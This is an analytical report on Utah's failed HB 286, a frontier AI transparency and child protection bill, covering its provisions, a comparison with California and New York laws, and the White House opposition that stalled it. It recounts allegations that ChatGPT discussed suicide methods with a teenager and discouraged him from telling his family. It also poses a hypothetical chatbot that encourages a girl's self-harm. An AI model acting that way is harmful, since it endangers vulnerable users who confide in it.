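HB 286 would have let the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both figures are in the bill's text and in the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026), though some reports give only the first. Any money recovered would have gone into an account for enforcing the law.

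The fiscal note assumes one first-time violation a year, which would bring in $1 million. It estimates that administration and enforcement would cost $227,700 a year starting in fiscal year 2027, split between the Department of Commerce and the attorney general's office.

### The Raine case and two examples

Fiefia said the bill was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). He opened the January 27 hearing with Raine's story, according to Ginos's local newspaper article *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (2026), which misprints Raine's surname as "Reid".

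The story comes from *Raine v. OpenAI*, a complaint that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it ahead of competitors. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

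Fiefia told the committee that the death "was preventable" and presented the family's account as fact, but it remains an allegation in a complaint. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still pursuing such claims against OpenAI in San Francisco.

If the Raines' account is accurate, their son suffered the kind of harm the child protection plan was meant to address. It would not matter whether GPT-4o itself was a frontier model, as long as OpenAI had trained one and met the revenue test.

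#### A large developer's chatbot

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has trained a frontier model and runs a chatbot with 50 million monthly users. In its child protection plan, the company promises that the chatbot will stop and show a crisis line whenever a user mentions self-harm. Instead, over several weeks, the chatbot encourages a 15-year-old in Provo to hurt herself, and she does.

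Her parents tell the company on June 1. A person who had sent her the same messages would probably count as reckless, so this is a child safety incident and the company has until June 16 to report it. The company might object that the girl caused her own injury, because the bill's definition of a child safety *risk* expressly includes self-harm but its definition of a child safety *incident* doesn't repeat those words. The objection is weak, since it would mean that a company had to plan for a danger it never had to report, but more careful drafting would have avoided it.

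The company's liability depends on whether it followed its plan and reported on time. If it did both and the safeguard simply missed these conversations, it has probably not violated the bill, even though a child was hurt. If it had switched the safeguard off and then failed to report, a court could find two violations, with a maximum penalty of $4 million, or 0.02% of the company's revenue. The company might therefore worry more about the publicity than the fine.

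The girl's parents cannot sue under HB 286, because it lets only the attorney general and employees who suffer retaliation sue. But the bill does not change existing remedies, so they could still bring an ordinary injury claim like the Raines'. The published plan might help them by showing that the company knew of the risk and had promised to deal with it.

#### A small companion app

Now suppose the same messages come from a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. A start-up with 30 employees runs the app on a model rented from a large developer. The app has 2 million monthly users, many of them teenagers.

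The start-up has not trained a frontier model and earns far less than $500 million, so it needs no plan and does not have to report the incident. The large developer's child protection plan has to cover only chatbots the developer operates itself, so the plan can leave out the app. The developer's public safety plan covers the underlying model if it is a frontier model, but an injury to one teenager does not count as a catastrophic risk.

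The child faces the same danger in both examples, but the bill covers only the first. Fiefia had a separate bill on companion chatbots, HB 438. The size limits do spare start-ups the costs of HB 286, and start-ups were the companies Trump said he was most concerned about when he complained of a patchwork of state rules.

### What the bill leaves to companies

HB 286 doesn't restrict what a chatbot may say to a child, or require age checks, parental controls or crisis messages. It also sets no minimum safety standard for a company's plan. A company could comply by publishing a detailed plan with weak safeguards and following it. The bill relies on parents, journalists and officials to notice that the plan is weak, and on the company to respond to their criticism.

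Even that may be too optimistic, because a duty to follow a published plan does little unless someone checks compliance. Model Republic wrote that Google and OpenAI were already failing to follow their own safety plans, although California's similar law requires them to.

Critics thought Fiefia was asking for too much. In KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, argued that AI companies already respond quickly to market pressure. He also thought Fiefia's bills relied on speculative fears and the experience of "a handful of unrepresentative users". Fiefia answered that competition had made safety an afterthought, as the Raines allege happened with GPT-4o. One lawsuit cannot show how common the problem is, but the bill would have required companies to report incidents, which might have given Utah better evidence.

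Frazier also warned that Fiefia's bills could violate the First Amendment by controlling what information users can get from AI. This objection is stronger against a bill that restricts what chatbots may say, which HB 286 did not do. A company challenging HB 286 would more likely have argued that making it publish its plans and assessments was compelled speech.

Cullimore's objection that the bill reached into how companies build future models is partly right. A large frontier developer would have had to assess each new frontier model for catastrophic risk, publish a summary before releasing the model, and report on risks from models it uses only in-house. These duties would have applied before the public had used the product. However, the bill did not prescribe how to design or train a model.

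### Comparison with California and New York

HB 286's rules on catastrophic risk come largely from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers the same ten topics as the public safety plan in HB 286, in the same order and often in the same words.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is also similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act "closely tracks" California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's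 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The table compares HB 286 with SB 53 and with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | HB 286 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | At least 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
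| Plan for catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for risks to children | Yes | No | No |
| Who reports incidents | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours, critical safety incidents only | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or as the state agrees | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
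| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees of frontier developers | Mainly employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act |

HB 286 is stricter than California's SB 53 in several small ways. SB 53 counts a model's help with a weapon only if it is "expert-level", while HB 286 counts any assistance that could materially contribute to a catastrophe. In California, theft of model weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, but in Utah the theft alone would be enough. HB 286 expressly forbids misleading omissions as well as misleading statements.

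HB 286 is less demanding in other ways. California and New York make companies review their frameworks at least once a year, while HB 286 sets no fixed schedule. Unlike HB 286, both states also require every frontier developer, including small ones, to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

HB 286's whistleblower protections would have covered more employees than California's do, but those employees would have found it harder to win in court. In Utah, an employee would have had to prove that the company retaliated because of the report. In California, once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

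New York's law is the most demanding to comply with. Large developers must register with a state office, disclose their major owners and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office may consider adding reporting requirements. Utah's agency would have had no power to add topics to the plans. But New York's law, unlike HB 286, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

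A company that already complied with SB 53 could therefore have reused most of its California framework in Utah. It would have needed a new process for reporting to the Utah office and some legal work on the differences between the two laws, but the child protection plan would have been the larger new task.

### How much of the bill concerns children

The first substitute would have added 13 sections to the Utah Code. Most of them serve both of the bill's purposes:

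| Purpose | Sections | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Children only | Child protection plan (103) | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk only | Public safety plan (102) | 1 |
| Both | Definitions (101); summaries before release (104); misleading statements and redactions (105); incident and internal-use reports (106); penalties (107); enforcement account (108); severability (109); whistleblowers (201 to 204) | 11 |

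The bill is less balanced than this count makes it look. The public safety plan has ten required topics and the child protection plan has seven. In the shared reporting section, the 24-hour rule and the quarterly summaries apply only to catastrophic risk. Any company that had to write a child protection plan would also have to write a public safety plan, and a company without a covered chatbot would still have to comply with the rules on catastrophic risk.

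California's SB 53 has no provisions specifically for children. Compared with that law, HB 286 mainly adds the child protection plan, the child-safety summaries and the reporting of child safety incidents. If legislators had deleted the public safety plan and the rules on catastrophic risk, the bill's remaining sections would still have worked as a disclosure law for children's chatbots.

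## How the White House opposed HB 286 and how the bill died

Fiefia introduced HB 286 on January 20, 2026. It got through one committee, stalled on the House floor and died when the legislative session ended on March 6. The White House sent its memo a week after the bill stalled, but its officials had probably been talking to Fiefia before then. This makes their part in the bill's failure harder to judge than many reports suggest.

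### Timeline

Better Utah, an advocacy group that follows the legislature's records, lists the bill's steps through the House. BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service, gives the date of the last step.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Fiefia introduces HB 286 | Legislative record |
| January 27 | A House committee recommends the first substitute, 8–0, with two members absent | Committee report |
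| Around February 1 | White House officials begin urging Fiefia to drop the bill | One unnamed source, in Axios |
| February 5 | The bill reaches the House floor, and the House sets it aside | Legislative record |
| February 12 | The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs opposes the bill | The memo itself |
| February 15 | Axios reports the memo and the conversations with Fiefia | Published article |
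| March 3 | The House moves the bill from its floor calendar back to the Rules Committee | Legislative record |
| March 6 | The House files it among bills not passed, and the session ends | Legislative record |

HB 286 had early support. A Utah House committee voted for it unanimously, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for more AI regulation, endorsed it (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

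Andrew Wood, a regional director for an industry group, was already arguing that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with the much more technical matter of frontier model safety. According to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026), he thought combining the two made several provisions unworkable and would discourage companies from developing AI in Utah.

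On the House floor, Fiefia again told the story of Adam Raine. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which means setting it aside on the floor calendar without a vote. The House can come back to a circled bill later, but it never came back to HB 286.

Several accounts get parts of this sequence wrong. The memo is dated February 12, but *White House AI Policy Update* (2026), from the law firm Mintz, gives February 15, the day Axios published its report. The memo came a week after Snider's motion, though UPR places it a few days before. The legislative record shows no Senate action on the bill, yet Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) and PYMNTS both report that it died in the Senate. That mistake may come from early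 reports that the White House had sent the memo to a senator.

### The February memo

The memo has a short heading and one sentence. The White House office wrote only that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, that the bill was "unfixable", and that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

The memo contains no legal argument. The office did not claim that HB 286 would violate the Constitution or conflict with a federal regulation, and it did not mention Trump's December order, children, or child safety. It proposed no amendment, and the word "unfixable" suggests that none would have been enough. The office also did not define "AI Agenda", so a legislator could not tell from the memo which parts of the bill the White House objected to, or whether it would have accepted the child protection plan on its own.

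The memo also has no signature and no named recipient. Axios reported that it went to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, while Mitchell (2026) wrote in *'Social Media Murdered My Son'* that it went to the bill's sponsor. Deseret News (2026) reported that it went to several top lawmakers. These accounts are compatible if the office sent copies to more than one person. Cullimore had no vote in the House, but he could have made it hard for the bill to pass the Senate, so a message to him may have made a House vote seem less worthwhile.

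Advocates and Carson blamed David Sacks for the memo. Their guess is reasonable given his job and his criticism of California's similar law, but they offered no document or named witness to support it. Mitchell reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios heads, had not taken an official position against the bill.

The memo is public, but the account of what happened in private is less certain because Axios relied on a source who cited conversations with the White House. The source said officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to advance the bill, and had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable. The source added that, according to a White House official, nothing Fiefia could do would make that official happy.

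On-the-record statements support some of this account. Fiefia told Axios that he and the White House "did not fully align on the path forward", so there had been some discussion. He later said the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The memo called the bill "unfixable", which is consistent with the source's claim that officials had offered no changes. But the number of conversations, their dates and the official's remark come only from the unnamed source.

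### Whether the White House stopped the bill

The White House sent the memo after the February 5 halt, so the memo cannot have caused it, but the earlier conversations might have. If the "past two weeks" in the Axios report is exact, those conversations began around February 1, a few days before Snider's motion. If the phrase is approximate, they could have begun after the halt. The source described conversations with Fiefia, not with Snider or other House leaders, and none of the reports gives Snider's reason for the motion.

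House leaders could have had doubts of their own. Cullimore had criticized the bill in January, and so had industry. A majority leader might also circle a bill to give its sponsor time to negotiate changes. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that the White House pressured the House.

The case that the White House kept the bill from coming back is stronger. After the floor halt, the House had 26 days to take the bill up again before it returned to the Rules Committee, and the memo came early in that period. Cabrera reported that in the week after the memo became public, House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he understood the administration's concerns and the House would keep studying the legislation. Fiefia told NPR that the bill did not get a vote because the White House intervened.

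Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, agreed. She said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* that the "mid-session attack memo" had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." Fiefia and McKay both wanted the bill to pass and had reason to blame an outsider, but Schultz's comments support their account. The White House probably turned a delay into a defeat, although the bill might have failed anyway.

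### The reasons offered for the opposition

In its statements to reporters over the following weeks, the White House never explained what it objected to in HB 286. On February 26, an official answered Axios' question about the bill by saying that the administration "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections," but did not identify a problem with it (*Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*, 2026).

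A White House spokesperson's reply to Mitchell was no more specific. The spokesperson said Trump wanted a framework that "protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property, and safeguards communities", and that the administration was having productive conversations with state leaders while it worked with Congress on national legislation. In late March, an official repeated to NPR, on background, that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo.

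The administration's general preference for federal rules is the closest available explanation for its opposition. White House officials said they supported protections for children but argued that the rules should ultimately come from Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, officials would object to almost any significant state AI bill until Congress acted. That would explain why they proposed no amendments, since no amendment could turn a state bill into federal law.

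Huo Jingnan, an NPR reporter, gave KUER a similar interpretation, saying that the White House regards AI as this generation's space race and that deregulation comes first in the AI action plan it released in July 2025. The memo's "AI Agenda" may refer to that plan, though the memo does not make this explicit.

#### National security

Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had expressed national security concerns, but he did not explain them when the station asked. McKell supported the bill, so he had no obvious reason to invent an objection to it, but his account is second-hand.

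Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", according to Cabrera. That does not accurately describe HB 286, which put duties on companies and excluded the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill also let companies redact their published plans to protect national security.

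HB 286 would have required companies to tell a state office when someone stole a frontier model's weights, and to give it regular summaries of the risks from models they used only in-house. A federal official might make the more careful objection that a state agency shouldn't hold such sensitive information, but neither McKell nor Schultz made that argument publicly. It also has little to do with a plan for protecting children who use chatbots.

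Michael Toscano, who directs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive. He told KUER that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on Nvidia chip exports to China, which Toscano considered a much greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

Toscano's reply is a fair challenge to Sacks's consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection. Someone could be wrong about chip exports and still be right that a state should not collect reports on frontier models. Toscano also assumes that Sacks was behind the memo.

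### Reactions in Utah

#### Fiefia

Fiefia was conciliatory at first. He told Axios that he appreciated the White House's "engagement" and hoped to find common ground. He told KUER that the memo was the start of a "future partnership and dialogue", not an attempt to shut the bill down. That description is hard to reconcile with the memo's word "unfixable", but he was still trying to save the bill and needed votes from legislators who didn't want a fight with Trump.

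He became more direct after the session ended. "Silencing states is not the answer," he told Bloomberg Government in March, though he said he also supported a federal standard. By April, he was running for the state Senate and telling voters that the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI" and that this was wrong. According to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), he argued that defending states' rights matters most when one's own party holds the White House, because it shows a commitment to principle.

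#### Cox

Governor Spencer Cox said at a Politico event in Washington in February that "regulation should be left to the states." He said it was "one thing" for a company to develop its model in competition with China, but that he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." KUER reported that he expected the Supreme Court to back him.

In his remarks, Cox rebuked the White House but did not clearly endorse HB 286. He distinguished between developing a model and selling a product to children, and HB 286 covered both. His argument strongly supports the bill's child protection plan but gives much less support to its rules on catastrophic risk.

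#### Legislative leaders and state officials

Other Utah Republicans used nearly the same distinction as a reason not to advance the bill. On March 2 Schultz told Deseret News that it would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids" and into "troubling" areas of regulation that lawmakers needed more time to work through. The next day Cullimore said HB 286 departed from Utah's usual approach by shaping a widely applicable technology instead of responding to a particular use of it.

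Margaret Busse, who runs the state's Department of Commerce and oversees its AI policy office, agreed with Cullimore that Utah should regulate how companies deploy AI, not how they develop it. She said the state considers AI algorithms product features that it should regulate, not protected speech. According to Cabrera, Republican leaders also worried that rules on development would encourage companies to leave the country for places with laxer laws.

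Fiefia had tried to answer this objection at the committee hearing, saying that his bill would not touch development or "micromanage algorithms". He only wanted companies to tell the public how they would keep children and everyone else safe, and to report incidents. He was right about model design, but he did not address the assessments that the bill required before models were released.

Some Utahns wanted more time. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026), published the same day as the memo, argued that a few weeks were not enough to find a sound legal approach and that lawmakers should first study how regulating the development of new models would affect child safety.

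The leaders held up HB 438, Fiefia's narrower bill on companion chatbots, as a better way to protect children, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with it. The bill would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, barred them from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and made them refer suicidal users to crisis services. It passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Both of Fiefia's chatbot safety bills therefore failed that session.

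#### Parents and advocates

ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, sent state leaders a letter from parents who had lost children or seen them harmed. The parents called HB 286 "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objections, legal arguments or amendments. Jennie DeSerio, who signed the letter, told Deseret News that no parent in America "can outsmart an algorithm." Her son died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about suicide. HB 286 would not have covered TikTok's feed, because it applied to chatbots and frontier models, but she saw the bill as a chance to avoid repeating the mistakes of social media.

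About a dozen child-safety groups, led by McKay's, also wrote to the legislature's leaders, arguing that nothing in the bill conflicted with Republican priorities. Axios reported that her group then paid a "few thousand dollars" for digital billboards, scheduled to rotate among four places in downtown Salt Lake City for a week from February 26. One read, "Hey, David Sacks. Stay away from our AI transparency bills." Another carried the claim that 90% of Utahns supported AI transparency and child safety legislation.

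#### What the polls show

The 90% figure matches the January poll that Public Opinion Strategies conducted for two of the bill's backers. According to the announcement in Utah Policy, 90% of Utah voters favored making AI developers adopt safety protocols to both control critical risks and protect children, and 76% of all voters strongly favored this.

The announcement paraphrases the question and does not give the sample size. As paraphrased, the question combines critical risks and children, so the poll can't show how many voters would have supported the rules on catastrophic risk alone. The question also mentions no costs or counterarguments, which tends to raise support. The poll came before the memo, so it could not measure whether Republican voters would change their minds after learning that Trump's White House opposed the bill.

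Two other surveys make the general result more believable, though not the exact number. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), which surveyed more than 500 Utah voters in December 2025, found that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. The institute opposes federal preemption, so it was not a neutral pollster either.

The Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank that favors leaving more to parents, found that voters gave parents, technology companies and schools more responsibility than government for children's safety with AI. In its survey, 80% said monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state government's, according to Deseret News. Yet 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. These answers are consistent, because a parent can accept responsibility for monitoring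 a child's chatbot use and still want the company to disclose the risks.

### Fiefia's election and the prospect of a 2027 bill

Fiefia made AI regulation the center of his campaign for the state Senate. His opponent in the Republican primary, Senator Dan McCay, was glad that HB 286 had failed. McCay told AP that the bill's whistleblower protections and public disclosure of risks went beyond child safety, and that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." He was also "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations".

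Fiefia won the June 23 primary with 69.5% of the vote to McCay's 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast, and won the seat in November. The result shows that a Republican in his district could openly oppose the White House on AI and still win easily. It is weaker evidence that voters cared about HB 286 itself, because some of the vote against McCay may have reflected wider dissatisfaction with incumbents. Senate President Stuart Adams and Representative Trevor Lee lost their primaries the same night, according to KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee, Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature*.

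Fiefia has said he will return to the subject, but he has given mixed signals about how. After the session he told KSL that he would work with industry and others to "refine the approach" before the legislature met again. The same week, he told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. In August, Rikard-Bell (2026) reported in *It's too late for the midterms* on Utah lawmakers' plans for the 2027 session, but these concerned the use of AI in election campaigns.

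As of November 29, Broadband Breakfast still considered it uncertain whether he would introduce a frontier AI bill in 2027. He would have some advantages in the Senate, where McKell will be majority whip and Cullimore will be gone. But the bill would also have to pass the House, where HB 286 stopped.

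## Does the opposition contradict the carve-out? The argument premise by premise

Critics who accuse the Trump administration of contradicting itself over HB 286 rely on three premises:

1. The administration undertook to leave state child-safety laws alone.
2. HB 286 was a child-safety law.
3. The undertaking ruled out the kind of opposition that the White House mounted.

If all three premises are true, the administration broke a promise. Most critics argue for one or two of them and assume the rest. They also refer to different promises. Some cite the carve-out in the order, others what David Sacks said at the signing, and some seem to mean a looser understanding between the White House and the Republicans who had objected to blocking state AI laws.

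### Who makes the charge

ARI made this argument in a press release soon after Axios reported the memo. It called HB 286 a "Kids AI Safety Bill" and accused the White House of acting "despite promises to leave kids safety legislation untouched", but didn't say which promises it meant. ARI also described the memo as an "effort to preempt" the bill, which is inaccurate because lobbying against a bill is not preemption.

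The fullest version of the argument is in the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026), an opinion piece that Deseret News ran in late February. The institute called the child-safety exception a compromise with Trump voters who had opposed the order. It argued that the order's language and Sacks had both made clear that the "new powers would not be used to oppose child safety regulations", and that the White House then "reneged on its compromise with red state lawmakers". The institute was right about Sacks but wrong about the order's language, because the exception limits only the recommendation to Congress.

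The institute also found it significant that Utah met serious resistance before Colorado, New York or California did. Compact, a political magazine, made the same argument and called the administration's talk of "woke" blue-state laws a canard. The order in which states met resistance is weak evidence, because a memo from a Republican White House has influence with Republican legislators and very little with Democrats in Sacramento or Albany. The White House therefore had good reason to write to a state like Utah even if it disliked California's law more.

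Model Republic's complaint went beyond child safety. Sacks had said he wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, spare start-ups and go after only the most onerous laws. Fiefia had mostly copied California's SB 53, exempted small companies and let large ones choose their own safeguards. Model Republic added that Sacks had praised New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for moving her state's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, yet gave Fiefia no credit for following the same model.

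Sacks could consistently welcome Hochul's changes to New York's bill and dislike a copy of SB 53 in Utah. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, so moving it toward SB 53 reduced the burden on companies, while Utah had no such law and a copy of SB 53 would have added a burden. The rest of Model Republic's complaint, that Sacks misdescribed his aims, is harder to answer, but it would apply equally to a bill that never mentioned children, so it does not depend on the carve-out.

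Justin Haskins, a vice president at the Heartland Institute, criticized the memo in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He argued that if the bill had flaws, the White House should have proposed fixes, such as clearer definitions or different penalties, and that child safety has long been among the states' powers. He did not accuse the administration of contradicting itself, and neither argument implies that it did.

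The law firm Mintz noted the tension in its February 27 report, writing that the order had "hinted at" an exemption for state child-safety laws and that the administration had "nevertheless opposed" the Utah bill. But the firm also offered a way to reconcile the two. It wrote that the order "does not categorically exempt all state AI laws that invoke child safety rationales" and that the administration appears to keep the discretion to challenge measures it considers onerous.

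Mintz was less careful about the bill. It described Fiefia as worried about the "catastrophic risks" that chatbots may pose to children, but HB 286 defined catastrophic risks and risks to children separately. The firm also implied that HB 286 was "narrowly tailored to transparency and child protection". Clients who relied on that description would have thought the contradiction clearer than it was.

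### The letter from Republican legislators

On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump about the pressure on Utah and other states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. Thirteen signatories were from Ohio and two were from Utah, Representative Paul Cutler and Senator Heidi Balderree. Neither of the bill's sponsors, Fiefia and McKell, signed.

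In their letter, the legislators never mentioned the December order, its exception for child safety or anything Sacks had promised, although Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (March 13) told clients that the letter "points to the carve-out language" in that order. The passage Mintz quoted is a general defense of state laws "addressing transparency, youth safeguards, and other AI risks". The only order the legislators cited is one from January 2025 on American leadership in AI, which they used to argue that state laws serve Trump's own goal of "human flourishing".

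They wrote that states try out policies that can later inform national ones, and that discouraging states from passing laws infringes federalism, a principle conservatives have long defended. They accepted that the administration had an interest in preventing inconsistent rules and offered to help, but asked it to stop trying to block state AI laws, including those from Republican legislatures. The letter shows that a number of Republicans objected to what the White House was doing, but it isn't evidence that they thought it had broken a promise.

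The letter is also weak evidence that the memo created new opponents. According to StateScoop, ARI assembled it, as it had a similar letter to Congress in June 2025. More than 260 state legislators signed the earlier letter, and 51 of them signed the new one, which would be all of its signers. But a Republican needs more nerve to sign a complaint to Trump about his own officials than to sign a letter to Congress.

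ARI delivered the letter to the White House on the day it was dated, according to Rocco in *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*. The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about it.

### What the administration undertook

The order's text offers very little support for the critics' argument. The carve-out limits only what two advisers may propose to Congress. A promise to leave child-safety laws alone would also have to cover lawsuits, grants and persuasion.

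Some child-safety advocates had made this point about the order themselves. PACT's *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* quoted Sacks's promise and replied that nothing in the order created an exception to the threat of lawsuits. In December, NEPC published a similar warning by Casey Mock. They were right, so nobody can now say that the memo broke the order.

But their warnings support the version of the charge that relies on Sacks. He had said the administration was "not pushing back" on child safety, and PACT and Mock objected because people were hearing a wider assurance than the order gave. The wider assurance also spread in the press. Deseret News reported in March that the order empowered the Justice Department to preempt state policies but had carve-outs for child safety, which would lead most readers to think the exception limited the department.

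Sacks's assurance can fairly be attributed to the administration. He spoke in the Oval Office with the president present, he said "we", and Trump had just given him a leading part in carrying out the order. Critics accuse the White House of inconsistency, and acting against the assurance would be inconsistent even though it was not legally binding.

A third possibility is that the general spirit of the exception implied the undertaking. The drafters added the exception after Republicans objected to the leaked draft, so it looks like part of a bargain in which the objectors would accept the order and keep their child-safety laws. This is plausible, but nobody has published the terms of such a bargain. Trump's statement of purpose in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less helpful to the states than the bargain would suggest.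 He wanted a national framework to ensure that "children are protected" and, until Congress passed one, wanted his administration to "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States". A president could sincerely hold both aims and still oppose a state's child-safety law.

### Whether HB 286 was a child-safety law

HB 286 dealt with both children's chatbots and catastrophic risks, so whether the opposition contradicts the carve-out depends on how one classifies a mixed bill. Four reasonable tests give different results.

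The Utah Legislature titled HB 286 "Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments", and the bill would have created a chapter called the "AI Transparency Act". The official one-sentence description refers to "transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier artificial intelligence models" and doesn't mention children. Child protection appears in only one of the 11 items in the official summary of the bill, although it is in the headings of both parts of the new chapter, "Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Child Protection" and "Public Safety and Child Protection Whistleblower Protections". On balance, someone who read only the first page would expect a law about frontier models.

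The test of purpose, however, favors treating the bill as a child-safety law, at least if the sponsor's own account counts. Fiefia opened both his committee presentation and his argument on the House floor with a teenager's death. According to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), he told the committee that companies would have to "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and then mentioned the public. The announcement in Utah Policy also put children first in its headline, although it then described the bill as a guard against "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

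A sponsor has reason to lead with the most popular part of a bill. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* was sympathetic to HB 286 but described it as "pitched as a child safety measure" and as mostly mirroring SB 53, which has no rules specifically for children. ARI's descriptions also varied with the audience. In February, ARI called HB 286 a kids' safety bill. Two weeks later, the letter it assembled for Republican legislators described the threatened bills as "mitigating risks at leading AI labs and safeguarding constituents, including young people", with the labs first. The fairest conclusion is that HB 286 had two sincere purposes and that its supporters emphasized whichever one suited the occasion.

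The main effect of HB 286 depends on what the bill is compared with. If no other state had regulated frontier AI, it would mainly have created new duties concerning catastrophic risk. But as of February 2026, companies that complied with California's SB 53 already had most of those duties, so for them the main addition would have been the child protection plan.

White House officials may have been making the other comparison. They wanted to get rid of laws like California's, and a copy in a Republican state would have made those laws harder to dismiss as blue-state policy. On that view, it did not matter that Utah's catastrophic-risk duties were redundant.

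The remaining test takes the bill provision by provision, and on that test HB 286 was partly a child-safety bill. The child protection plan, the child-safety summaries and the reports of child safety incidents plainly related to child safety, but the public safety plan, the reports on internal use and the rules on stolen model weights did not. Most sections served both purposes, so the penalties and whistleblower rules would count as child-safety provisions when they enforced the child protection plan but not when they enforced the public safety plan.

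This test seems the best of the four. A legislature can choose any title, and a sponsor can describe the bill however they like on the floor, without changing what companies have to do. The test also avoids an all-or-nothing answer, which the text of HB 286 doesn't support. But it leaves the critics with a weaker premise than they need, because someone who opposed the whole bill may have objected only to the parts unrelated to children.

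### Whether the undertaking ruled out lobbying

A White House that opposes a state AI bill can urge legislators to vote it down, sue after it becomes law, or ask Congress to preempt it. Legislators can still pass the bill despite the lobbying, and a judge may side with the state in a lawsuit. If Congress preempts the law, the state can no longer enforce it, even if its legislators and judges all support it.

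The carve-out limits only the order's request to Congress, so it did not cover the White House's lobbying against HB 286 in February 2026. The order's provisions on lawsuits and onerous laws did not apply to a pending bill either. In early March, Axios thought the most likely early targets were California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Mintz told its clients on March 13 that agencies were reviewing existing "and proposed" state laws, but the order does not mention proposed ones.

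Only the instruction on discretionary grants could put pressure on a state before it passed a law, and the memo did not mention grants. The White House could have sent Utah the same sentence without the order, so the Institute for Family Studies and Compact were mistaken to present the memo as a use of the order's new powers.

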